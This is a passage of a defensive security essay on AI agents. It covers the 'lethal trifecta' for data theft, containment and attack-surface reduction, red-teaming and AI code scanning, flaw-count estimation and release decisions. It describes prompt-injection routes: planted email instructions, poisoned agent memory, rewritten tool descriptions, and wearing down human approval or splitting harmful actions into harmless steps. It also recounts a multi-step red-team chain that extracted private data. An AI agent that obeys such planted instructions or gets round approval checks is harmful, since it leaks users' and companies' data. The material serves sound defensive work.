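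Central control also has a drawback. If thousands of companies build agents on the same model, an attacker's instruction that works on one agent may work on many of the others until the provider reacts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack this central control. Their makers can publish a better version, but each operator has to install it, just as with ordinary software.

### When a planted instruction leads to a data breach

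What happens after a model follows an attacker's instruction depends on what the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data out.

An agent that answers a shop's customer emails reads messages from strangers, looks up order records and sends replies. Because it does all three, an instruction planted in an email could make it send one customer's records to another.

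If the agent cannot look up records, the same instruction may produce a silly reply, but the attacker gains no private data. If it can look up records but only an employee sees its drafts, the instruction may distort a draft, but the records stay inside the company unless the employee sends them. If it processes only text that trusted employees wrote, an outsider has no obvious way to plant the instruction.

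The trifecta is therefore a quick way to decide which model-level weaknesses are urgent. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time against a program that summarises public web pages may be a nuisance, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time against the shop's email agent could expose customer records. Removing one of the three conditions also stops the theft however the attacker words the instruction, which no current change to a model is guaranteed to do.

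People often want a model that meets all three conditions. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving a model tools. An OpenClaw user who connects it to a messaging account and lets it browse the web and open files has usually created the other two conditions as well. The third is easy to miss, because any tool that contacts an outside server might carry data out, even if it isn't meant for sending messages.

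The trifecta covers only theft, but an agent that can delete files or make payments can do serious damage without private data or a way to send it out. As a broader check, David C suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the owner could not tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, a language model may be the wrong choice.

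Agents that remember earlier work complicate both checks. Schneier and Raghavan, in the passage Willison quotes, point out that a summary of a conversation can include the planted instruction. An agent might read a stranger's web page on Monday, when it has no access to private files, and save a summary of the page. On Tuesday its owner gives it access to the company's accounts and asks it to email a report. All three conditions are then present, even though the agent reads nothing from a stranger that day.

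## Designing products to withstand flaws nobody has found yet

Removing one of the three conditions for data theft protects even against planted instructions that nobody has written yet. Makers can protect ordinary software in a similar way. Anticipatory security uses design, testing or containment to reduce the harm from flaws before anyone has found them.

Unlike patching, designing a product to withstand unknown flaws can begin before anyone finds one. Patching quickly still matters, but attackers may not leave much time for it. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, have seen AI agents rediscover bugs within hours. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that fast automated attacks are decades old, and that the defences that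 prevent them are neither new nor dependent on AI.

Anticipatory security also doesn't require predicting a particular attack. The security engineer Niels Provos suggests asking what attackers could do after finding any bug, instead of which bugs they will find. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) gives a personal reason for this advice, a bug in networking code that Provos added to OpenBSD in November 1998. An outsider could crash the system by sending the right sequence of numbers. The bug survived 27 years of unusually careful review before Claude Mythos Preview found it in April 2026. Provos then reproduced the discovery with three other models, one of them open-weight.

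### Removing a whole class of flaw

In C and C++, programmers have to make sure the program never writes past the end of a region of memory or uses memory it has already released. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, check for these errors automatically. A faulty program either fails to compile or stops when the error occurs, so the mistake causes a crash at worst and does not give an attacker control. This is Anderson's second escape, in which one fix removes many bugs, including those nobody has found.

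The best evidence comes from Android, where Google wrote much of the new code in Rust and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. It had found one likely memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. The historical rate for its C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million lines. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if Google had missed nine out of ten flaws in the Rust code, the rate would still be about 500 times lower than for C and C++.

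Rewriting old code is expensive, discards years of repairs and can introduce new mistakes. TechInformed reports that some companies now use Mythos Preview to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages. This should reduce the labour, but the result still needs testing. Using a safe language for new code is cheaper, and it also addresses flaws in that code, where OpenBSD and Firefox had shown no steady improvement.

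Makers who keep their old code can use smaller versions of the same remedy. SC Media's *Reducing Attack Surface & Evaluating Efficiency in Agents* (2026) describes how the Linux kernel's developers replaced strncpy, a text-copying function that programmers often misused, with more specific functions. Some new phones have memory tagging, in which the processor labels each piece of memory and stops a program that uses the wrong label. Provos credits the researcher Dino Dai Zovi with the point that people may replace their hardware before anyone can rewrite the world's C and C++ code.

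Memory safety would do little for many AI platforms, whose worst flaws are of other kinds. Most of the MCP flaws in He and colleagues' sample came from failing to check input. Developers can prevent many of these flaws by never building a command as a line of text. Instead, the program gives the operating system the command's name and a separate list of arguments, so a semicolon in a stranger's file name stays part of the file name. A single shared identity check would have prevented 13 of OpenClaw's flaws. No current model offers an equivalent safeguard against prompt injection.

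### Removing what outsiders do not need to reach

Attack-surface reduction means deleting, disabling or restricting access to code that a product does not need to expose. The flaws in that code may remain, but fewer people can reach them.

In November 2026, a flaw affecting OpenSSH made certain accounts accept any password between 257 and 1,024 characters long on Linux systems with a particular combination of components (Arghire, 2026, *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass*). The developers told affected operators to switch off password login immediately. Operators who already allowed only cryptographic keys were protected from this bypass without knowing about the flaw. The developers also said the root cause was outside OpenSSH, so even a perfect review of OpenSSH's own code might have missed it.

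Anthropic tried to find such opportunities systematically. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, described a project in which Claude mapped the code that outsiders could reach in 25 open-source projects. Claude flagged 493 issues in more than 5 million lines of code, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*. An issue could be any of three things, which Constantin also counted for the 11 projects that require users to log in:

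| What counted as an issue | Number in the 11 projects with a login |
|---|---|
| Code that outsiders can reach although the default setup does not need it | 93 |
| Settings that together weaken a protection | 61 |
| Complex or sensitive code that runs before the check meant to guard it | 37 |

The code reachable before login gives an attacker more places to look for a flaw. Anthropic said this code was not immediately exploitable on its own, according to *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 493 findings are not 493 vulnerabilities, although The Next Web's headline called them flaws.

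The conflicts between settings are closer to real flaws. Claude found 162 risky combinations that the software accepted without a warning, and 94 of them switched off a security control. In four unrelated projects, an administrator could block a computer by name, but the rule did nothing if another setting stopped the server from looking up names. In another program, one setting required visitors to prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting, meant only to delay that check, cancelled it. For 21 years, an administrator who chose both settings would have believed the server required a certificate when anyone could connect.

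The figure of 493 counts what Claude flagged, not how many changes maintainers accepted. OpenSSH's release notes credit Rohlf with at least three changes. The most relevant one involves about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code. Strangers could reach this code before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded that type of key, because the server read the key before checking whether its type was allowed. OpenSSH (2026) reversed the order in August 2026. Claude then found two gaps in the fix, one of which let a visitor misstate the key's type.

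Two months later, in October, OpenSSH's next release enabled a signature method based on the same algorithm, so code that most servers hadn't needed in August now had a use. A maker therefore has to repeat this kind of review as the product changes.

Security researcher Halvar Flake said of Anthropic's work that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works". This is an expert's opinion, since nobody has measured whether the 25 projects suffered fewer attacks afterwards. Rohlf argues that fixing even a critical vulnerability reveals nothing about the ones that remain. That is slightly too pessimistic, given that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code halved as people kept repairing it. But removing access protects against many unknown flaws at once, which a single repair normally doesn't.

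When a maker wants to remove a feature, someone usually relies on it. To stop attackers from inferring secrets, OpenSSH's October release made its data compression less effective. The release also disabled two options on a few very old operating systems. OpenClaw's makers write that hardening took some features away from ordinary users, mostly to counter threats that arise when several people share one agent.

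OpenClaw's developers also moved functions out of the core program and into plug-ins, so a user who connects only one of its 15 messaging services does not have to run code for the other 14. But the benefit depends on which plug-ins people install, because some add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace have been malicious.

### Containing the damage

Containment limits what an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw. Since version 10.0, OpenSSH has run the code that handles logins as a separate program. This program has its own area of memory, so an attacker who takes it over has less influence on the rest of the server, as heise's *OpenSSH 10 relies on standards for quantum-safe key exchange* explains.

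Operators can apply the same idea to a network by blocking all outbound traffic from a server except to addresses on an approved list. With Log4j, this would have stopped a victim's server from downloading the attacker's code, even if the owner had never heard of the library. Provos claims that every Log4j break-in that mattered relied on such a download.

Provos also recommends letting computers run only approved programs, and replacing passwords with physical security keys. Provos estimates from public breach reports that these two controls and outbound blocking would together have impeded about 65% of the incidents. This estimate was made in hindsight, and an impeded attacker may find another way in. Google's experience with security keys is firmer evidence. The company has reported no theft of an employee's login through phishing since it introduced them around 2010.

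Narrow permissions limit the harm an attacker can do even with full control of an account. In July 2020, attackers tricked their way into Twitter's administrative tools and hijacked more than 130 accounts, which was possible because the tools could change any account. Provos would tie access to the task. A support worker with a ticket from one customer could open only that customer's record, and a separate system would verify that the ticket is real.

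This suits the shop's email agent particularly well. If the shop has 50,000 customers and the agent can search every order, one successful prompt injection could expose all of those customers' orders. The shop can instead have the customer log in, then have ordinary software give the agent only that customer's orders. An attacker who takes complete control of the model then gets only their own orders. The model must not determine whose records the software fetches, because a planted instruction could change the result.

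An agent that needs to read untrusted material, such as a stranger's web page, can have a separate model read it in its own process, without access to private files or any tool that can send or delete data. That model returns answers in a fixed format, such as a price, a date or one of five categories, and ordinary code checks the format before passing the answer on. An instruction planted in the page can still make the price wrong, but its wording can't reach the part of the system that has the private data, as it could if the model returned a summary. This design is less flexible, because the reading model can report only what the format allows.

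Credentials need limits too. An agent that proposes code changes can have its own account, with permission to submit proposals but not approve them. If its access key expires after an hour, a thief who finds the key in a log the next day can't use it. GitHub had to replace critical secrets after its breach in May 2026, and short-lived ones would have reduced that work.

An experiment summarised by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, roughly measured how well three levels of protection defended OpenClaw. The testers connected it to a model stripped of its training to refuse harmful requests, then tried 91 hostile prompts against each level. Isolating the agent's commands cut the success rate of credential theft from 50–67% to zero. Network restrictions cut attempts to gain control of the surrounding system from 40% to zero. Attacks that planted lasting instructions in the agent's memory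 got past all three levels.

These percentages come from few attempts. The prompts covered six kinds of attack, or about 15 prompts per kind if divided evenly. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all 15 times about a fifth of the time. The prompts were also fixed in advance. Still, the experiment tested the right thing, because the testers assumed that the model would obey the attacker and measured what the attacker could get. The memory result makes sense because an agent has to be able to write to its own memory, so isolating it from other systems does not prevent a harmful entry.

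Provos considers cost the main obstacle to containment. To block outbound traffic, an engineer has to record which connections a business uses, test the rules without enforcing them, add exceptions and then block the rest in stages. This used to take several senior specialists. Provos thinks one engineer with AI help can now do most of it. That claim is plausible, but it is based on experience rather than a study.

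### Detecting an attack and undoing it

Some attacks will get through, so a product also needs ways to notice them and undo their effects. Logs should show what an agent read, which tools it used and what it sent. The maker should store these logs where the agent cannot change them, because an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

A decoy can expose an attack whose method nobody knows. The owner might leave a fake access key among the agent's files. No legitimate task uses the key, so an attempt to log in with it strongly suggests that someone has stolen data, whether through prompt injection, a malicious skill or an unknown flaw. The alarm should go off when someone tries to use the key, not when the agent reads the file, which it might do for a legitimate reason. *The Fine Art of Frustrating the Adversary* (Burton, 2026), from Cisco Talos, likewise recommends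 deception, along with watching for unusual behaviour, to make an intruder's next move slower and riskier.

After an alarm, the owner needs to cut off access quickly. If each agent has its own credentials, the owner can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. The owner can then restore files, settings and the agent's memory from saved copies. Memory is the hardest to restore because the owner has to know when the harmful entry arrived. A log that records the source of every entry would let the owner delete everything that came from one web page.

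Rollback can restore a deleted file but cannot take back a customer's data once an attacker has it. Delays and limits help with actions that are hard to reverse. Delaying a payment by an hour gives someone time to cancel it, and a cap of 20 outgoing emails an hour limits a leak that nobody notices until morning. A cap can also limit the damage from malfunctions that don't involve an attacker. One OpenClaw user reported that the agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours.

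These measures have ongoing drawbacks. Detailed logs contain private information, which makes them a target for attackers, and people soon ignore an alarm that often goes off for no reason. Detection also happens only after an attack has begun, so it is a poor substitute for containment when the attack takes seconds.

### What OpenClaw's users recommend

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied how OpenClaw's users and developers talk about its security. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and kept 162 that described a concrete concern. They also kept 180 of the 358 security issues on the project's GitHub page. Problems with access, such as missing logins and overly broad permissions, made up 35% of the weaknesses in these reports.

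The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions, which the researchers grouped into seven strategies:

| Strategy | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 27% | Give the agent an account that can only propose code changes |
| Isolation | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only access |
| Monitoring | 14% | Record what the agent did, for later review |
| Trust in skills and plug-ins | 12% | Write your own skills |
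| Credential management | 10% | Keep real credentials out of experiments |
| Human approval | 10% | Confirm each change before the agent makes it |
| Network restrictions | 10% | Keep the agent's interface off the public internet |

Least privilege, isolation, credentials and network restrictions are forms of containment and account for 64% of the suggestions, which fits the kinds of problem people reported. But the percentages measure how often commenters proposed a strategy, and an idea can be popular because it is easy to explain. Neither the comments nor the study measured whether any strategy prevented attacks. Akhond and colleagues also treated the reports as concerns and did not confirm that attackers could exploit the reported problems. Of the seven strategies, isolation and network restrictions have some experimental support from the small OpenClaw test.

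### Objections to restricting an agent

Restrictions make agents less useful. People install OpenClaw because it can read their messages, open their files and act on both. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because its developers get more done that way. A year earlier, it would have ruled this out. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of a failure from the damage it could do, and observes that the potential damage grows as agents gain access.

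The loss of usefulness depends on how the maker limits the agent's access, though. Most tasks need only a little of the access an agent could have. A coding agent that can change one project and run its tests is nearly as useful for that project as one that can also read the owner's email. Restrictions reduce usefulness most when a task combines private data, strangers' text and outgoing messages, and the owner then has to decide whether the convenience justifies the risk.

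Letting an agent take any action a person approves is less safe than it seems, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's records showed that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But if users approved harmful requests at the same rate, the prompts would stop only about 7% of them.

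Approval requests are more likely to work if they are rare. A maker can let the agent act freely inside an isolated copy of a project and have it ask for approval only before something leaves that copy, such as an email, a payment or a published change. Each request should show the exact message or command, because a summary written by the model could hide what a planted instruction had changed.

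Isolation has flaws of its own. OpenClaw's developers have closed several ways around its sandbox, and the testers in the experiment above found a subtle mistake in their own network rules. Isolation can also disappear for reasons outside the maker's control. OpenSSH lost its sandbox on Apple's newest development kit because Apple had removed the interface it used.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a product still needs a second flaw to get through the isolation layer around it. The arithmetic of layers shows how much this helps if the product and the layer do not share a weakness. The layer can also be much smaller than the product. A list of permitted addresses, for example, is easier to check than an agent with a language model, 15 messaging services and a marketplace of plug-ins. This is close to Anderson's third escape, in which testers can find every bug because the critical part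 is small.

### When nobody imagined the attack

The Log4j flaw shows how much foresight each method needs. Log4j was already written in a memory-safe language, which did not help because the flaw was not a memory error. Switching off the lookup feature in advance would have worked, but operators would have had to know that a logging library had one. Blocking outbound traffic required only a list of the places the server had legitimate reasons to contact. Owners can draw up that list by studying their own business, without guessing what attackers will do.

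Containment works best against an attack that nobody imagined, though decoys and backups also help. Reducing the attack surface works if the unknown flaw was in something the maker removed. Removing a class of flaw gives the most complete protection against new flaws of that class but none against other kinds.

Containment fails when an attack uses only what the product is allowed to do. If the shop's agent may issue refunds, a customer might persuade it to refund an order that arrived safely, without stealing data or escaping from a sandbox. A list of permitted addresses would not stop that. The shop can use ordinary software to limit the agent to one refund per order, paid only to the original card, with an employee's approval required above £50. An attacker may still get £50 with an argument nobody foresaw, but the shop has capped that loss in advance.

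## Testing an AI product before release and deciding whether to ship

A limit such as the shop's £50 refund cap works even if nobody finds the flaw behind an attack, but someone has to notice where limits are missing. A maker can also search for unknown flaws before release. Suppose an assistant reads its users' email, searches their company's files and sends messages, and its first customer has 2,000 employees. The assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, so a flaw in it could be expensive.

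The cheapest work should come first, because it tells later testers where to look:

1. List the product's assets, inputs and powers.
2. Write down who might attack it and how.
3. Scan the code with conventional tools and AI models.
4. Red-team the assembled product.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Keep a channel for outside reports and a fast way to update the product. Both must work before the first customer has it.

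### Assets, inputs and powers

The assistant's assets are the mailboxes, the company's files, the credentials it uses to reach them and anything it stores in memory. Its inputs include every email and attachment, every file it opens and every result a tool returns. Its powers include searching, sending and, less obviously, showing the user links, which can lead to malicious sites or carry data out in their URLs.

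Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends an inventory for each agent that covers plug-ins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as code. A tool description is the text that tells the model what a tool does, so a supplier who rewrites it can change the agent's behaviour without changing any program. Microsoft therefore advises makers to treat these descriptions as code and pin the version they use.

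This step finds powers that nobody meant to grant. For example, if the assistant searches files through an administrator's account, any employee could use it to reach the payroll folder. The step does not find programming errors, and it misses any component that people forget to list.

### Who might attack, and how

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had completed by October 2024. They advise testers to start with a possible harm and work backwards to the ways of causing it. For each attack, the team records who carries it out, the steps, the weakness that makes it possible and the effect. In one example, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, an assistant that summarises the user's email follows it and outputs a malicious link, and the user clicks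 the link. This attack works even if the assistant can't send anything.

Some possible entries for our assistant are:

| Who | Route | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer | Hides an instruction in an email | The assistant sends a contract to the scammer |
| A spy | Plants an instruction that the assistant saves in its memory | Files leak for weeks |
| An employee | Asks for a file that only managers may read | The employee sees colleagues' salaries |
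| A tool supplier | Rewrites a tool's description | The assistant passes every search to the supplier |
| A user with no bad intent | Asks it to "send the figures to Sam" | The wrong Sam gets them |

Bullwinkel and colleagues include users like the one in the last row because a system can do harm without an attacker. They also match the attacks to the model. A large model may follow an instruction written in base64, a text encoding, but a small one may not be able to decode it, so testing the small one that way would probably waste time.

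Written threats are only as good as the imagination of the people in the room. They are also guesses until someone tries them.

### Catalogues of known attacks

Public catalogues can help the team find attacks it did not think of. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics, the broad stages of an attack, and techniques, the methods used at each stage. EC-Council, a security training company, says the catalogue contains 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 real-world case studies. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE now updates it every month, and users can filter emerging threats from mature ones.

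The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is shorter. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released it on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes each risk in one line. The scammer's email in the table above would be "agent goal hijack", and the supplier's new description would be an "agentic supply chain" vulnerability. OWASP also uses the list to promote "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

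Both catalogues mostly describe attacks already carried out or demonstrated. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present this as a strength and name a past incident for six of the ten risks, but it also limits what the catalogues cover. Microsoft published its own list of ways agents fail in April 2025 and had to add seven categories after a year of testing. In one of these, material planted early in a session biases what the agent does many steps later. A team could have worked through every entry in the 2025 version without testing for this attack.

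Each catalogue entry also covers a huge number of attacks. A tester who tries one planted instruction and sees it fail can tick off "prompt injection", but has learned almost nothing about whether other planted instructions would work. The catalogues are useful as a minimum, and the team then has to look for attacks that its own product makes possible and that no entry describes.

### Scanning the code

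Conventional scanners look for patterns already associated with flaws, such as outside text ending up in a command. They are easy to run and repeatable, and they suit the old mistakes that recur in new AI software. They can't flag the assistant for sending payroll files to a stranger, because no general code pattern marks that as wrong.

AI models can find some flaws of that second kind. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tried 24 combinations of model and agent software on a gateway that passes requests to language models, a product much like the ones discussed here. They ran each combination twice on about 150 files and merged reports of the same flaw. After review, 265 distinct security flaws remained. The best combination, which used the model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight of the flaws turned up in only one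 model's results.

Price was a poor guide to how many flaws a model found. The cost per confirmed flaw ranged from about one cent to $2.90, and several cheap models found more flaws than expensive ones. Instructions made a large difference for some models. GLM-5.1, for example, found an average of 30.5 flaws when asked simply to look for vulnerabilities and 71.5 when the prompt also listed types of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms.

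Running several different models is usually a better use of money than running one model more times. In the AISLE test, Simecek and colleagues spent $66 on 12 passes split among three inexpensive models and found 70 of 95 known flaws. Four passes of the strongest model cost $128 and found 65.

Repeated scans can look thorough and still miss most vulnerabilities. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, each produced between 125 and 147 findings. People later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow. Sixteen of them never reached the AI model because an earlier stage used fixed rules to choose which code the model would examine, so even a hundred more scans would have missed them. Eight of the 16 were types of flaw that no rule covered.

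Someone also has to sort real findings from false ones. Between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test were false or unconfirmed, even after each model had rechecked its own work. The rechecking also threw out about a tenth of the distinct real flaws (security or otherwise) that the models had found. Checking whether a report recurs across repeated scans can help with sorting. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared five identical AI scans with a conventional scanner. About 85% of the AI findings that matched the conventional scanner's appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of the other AI findings. But the benchmark used one vendor's scanner as its reference, and an unmatched report may be a real flaw that the scanner missed.

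No scan of the code shows how the assistant's model will react to a cleverly worded email. For that, testers need the working product.

### Red-teaming the assembled product

Red-teamers should attack the assistant with its real model, tools, permissions and filters connected. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that the most effective attacks usually combine several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers got the model to reveal the names of internal functions by writing prompts in a language that was rare in its training data. They then planted an instruction that made it write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They would have missed the last two steps if they had tested the model alone.

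An old flaw can matter just as much. One AI product processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a specially made file could make FFmpeg contact machines inside the private network. The maker updated FFmpeg and isolated it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which runs many models through the same questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but cover only kinds of harm that someone has already defined. Microsoft built PyRIT, a tool that tries many attacks automatically and estimates how often each one works. People still choose the goals, and specialists have to judge answers about subjects such as medicine. Some harms remain hard to measure because a bad answer may not recur and people disagree about what counts as harmful.

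By June 2026, Microsoft had spent another year testing deployed agents. Its testers got past human approval more consistently than any other protection. They wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. With our assistant, a planted email might first ask it to find a supplier's contract, then to summarise the contract, then to copy in the supplier's "new accountant". Several attacks started with an outside message and ended with stolen data without anyone clicking on anything. Many of the worst attacks began with the testers asking the agent what tools it had.

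These are the best public accounts, but they come from the company that makes the products. Neither includes the number of failed attempts, so "most consistently exploited" can't be turned into a probability. A red team also can't report what it missed. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed how the AI industry used the term and concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". That seems right for a press release stating only that experts tested the product, but it is less fair to a test with a written scope, a count of attempts and a list of fixes.

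### Releasing in stages and hearing about flaws

Releasing the assistant first to 50 of the 2,000 employees tests it on real mail, which is stranger than the mail testers write. The release will reveal wrong recipients, confusing warnings and files the assistant should not have been able to open. It probably won't attract skilled attackers, so a month without an attack is weak evidence that the assistant could withstand a skilled one.

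The number of users is also a poor measure of what a small release puts at risk. If each assistant can search every company file, a successful attack on one of the 50 users exposes as much as an attack on one of the 2,000. The maker should limit which files the assistant can search as well as how many people can use it.

During this stage, the maker can send harmless planted instructions to some of the mailboxes and count how many the users notice or the logs show. A month without alarms is useful evidence that no real attacks of this kind occurred if 18 out of 20 planted instructions are detected, but very weak evidence if only two are.

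Outsiders will find flaws that all these steps missed, but the maker will learn of them only if outsiders know where to report them and someone reads the reports. Some finders will keep flaws secret or sell them instead. Reports also help only if the maker fixes the flaws, and repairs are often slow. The maker should therefore rehearse before release by sending out a harmless change and timing how long it takes to reach the last customer. It should also switch off the product's ability to send from a remote location and confirm that sending stops.

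### Estimating how many flaws remain

Suppose the maker's own team finds 40 flaws in the assistant and an outside firm, working separately, finds 30. Twelve are the same, so together they have found 58.

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the same idea on software documents. The in-house team had already found 12 of the outside firm's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, then its 40 flaws are 40% of the total:

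N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number they share. About 42 flaws would remain. Luck alone can move this a long way, since nine shared flaws would have given a total of 133 and 16 would have given 75.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Suppose the assistant really has 200 flaws, of which 20 are easy:

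| | Flaws | In-house team finds | Outside firm finds | Both find (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard | 180 | 24 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The teams would report the same three numbers, and the estimate would still be 100, but 142 flaws would remain instead of 42. The easy flaws create most of the overlap, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

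Two teams that rely on the same AI model tend to find the same flaws, which raises the overlap, m. If m rose from 12 to 20, the estimated total would fall to 60, with only ten flaws left to find. The product would look safer even though the teams had found fewer distinct flaws. Flaws that the model can't detect don't affect the estimate. Switching to another model from the same company may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or a base architecture. That study used multiple-choice questions, not searches for flaws.

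Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures let us check how large the error can be. GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 security flaws per run and 160 distinct flaws across its two runs, so the runs had 82 in common. If we treat the two runs as two teams, the formula estimates a total of at most 179. All the models together found 265, and there may be more, so the estimate was at least 32% too low.

Briand and colleagues found that no version of the capture-recapture method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that its estimates could be far too low. They recommend a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults.

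The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the in-house team tests the email functions and the outside firm tests file search, because they will find few of the same flaws however good they are. It also happens if someone counts one flaw twice because the two reports describe it differently. The teams must also agree on what a flaw is. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, points out that this depends on an organisation's security policy. An assistant that shows everyone the holiday calendar may break one company's rules but not another's.

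Spring doubts that there is a useful answer to how many flaws remain. Computing theory proves that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, and Spring argues that undiscovered flaws are in practice unlimited. The theorem does not prove this of any particular program, and reports of old flaws in OpenBSD did fall by half. But Spring's advice to invest in fast patching and systems that withstand attacks makes sense whether 42 flaws remain or 142. The estimate is most useful as a warning that many more flaws probably remain when two teams find 58 in total but only 12 of them are found by both.

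### What 300 failed attacks show

For prompt injection, the maker needs to estimate how often attacks succeed, because counting flaws doesn't work well. Suppose testers send the assistant 300 planted instructions and none works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

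A rate just below 1% is not reassuring for this product, because sending one such email to each of the 2,000 employees might get about 20 assistants to follow its instructions.

The rule also assumes the attempts are independent. If the 300 emails are 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results and supports a rate below 10%.

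Above all, a test result covers only attacks like those the testers tried. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about fuzzers. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery won't find it, however many times it runs. Similarly, testing with 300 English emails provides little evidence about how a product will handle an instruction hidden in an attached image. Attackers who adapt have also broken defences that passed fixed tests.

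The rule also applies to the small release. If 50 people use the assistant for 20 working days without an accidental leak, they have logged 1,000 days of use, and the leak rate is probably below 0.3% per person per day. At that rate, 2,000 people could still have up to six leaks a day.

### Choosing whether to ship

The maker should write down its conditions for release before the test results arrive. It gains from shipping early while its customers bear much of the harm, so it will be tempted to accept any result as good enough.

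Suppose the maker has fixed and retested all 58 known flaws, and 300 new injection attempts have failed. This is a good result, but it doesn't justify releasing the assistant as designed. At least 42 flaws probably remain, any of which might expose company files, and injection attempts could still succeed nearly 1% of the time.

Delaying the release for more tests would change this only slightly. On the optimistic estimate, a third team as good as the outside firm would find about 13 (30%) of the remaining 42 flaws and leave 29.

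Removing the assistant's ability to send messages outside the company does more, because it blocks the most direct way to steal a file, even through flaws no one has found yet. Ordinary software has to enforce the block by rejecting outside addresses. An approval button would be a weak substitute, given how often Microsoft's testers got past human approval. The software should also remove links and images that could carry data out. The assistant could still write a misleading draft or message the wrong colleague, but the customer could probably tolerate that. So the best choice is to ship without outside messages, starting with a small group of users who have access to limited files.

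Different evidence would lead to a different choice:

| Choice | When it fits | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ship as designed | The maker has fixed and retested every serious known flaw, and controls outside the model keep the worst loss tolerable | A tester gets one private file out by any route |
| Ship with a power removed | One power makes many possible flaws serious, and the product is useful without it | Restore the power if new testers can't get data past a control on it; remove more if they find another way out |
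| Limit to a small group | The main doubt is about everyday use, and the group's access caps the loss | Expand if staff and logs catch most planted attacks; stop if they miss them |
| Delay | A serious known flaw has no fix and no power whose removal would contain it, or the maker has no working way to update the product | Ship when the fix passes a new test, or when the maker can contain the flaw |

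An unusually high number of flaws is not by itself a reason to delay a release. If 50 of 58 flaws came from one faulty permission check, a single repair might remove them and others like them. One flaw can justify a delay if it lets a stranger read every mailbox.

### Signs of poor testing

A buyer who can't repeat the tests can still ask how the maker carried them out. Four answers should cause concern:

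- The testers used a fixed set of attacks, so a good score says little about attackers who adapt. They should write new attacks each time and change them after seeing how the defence responds.
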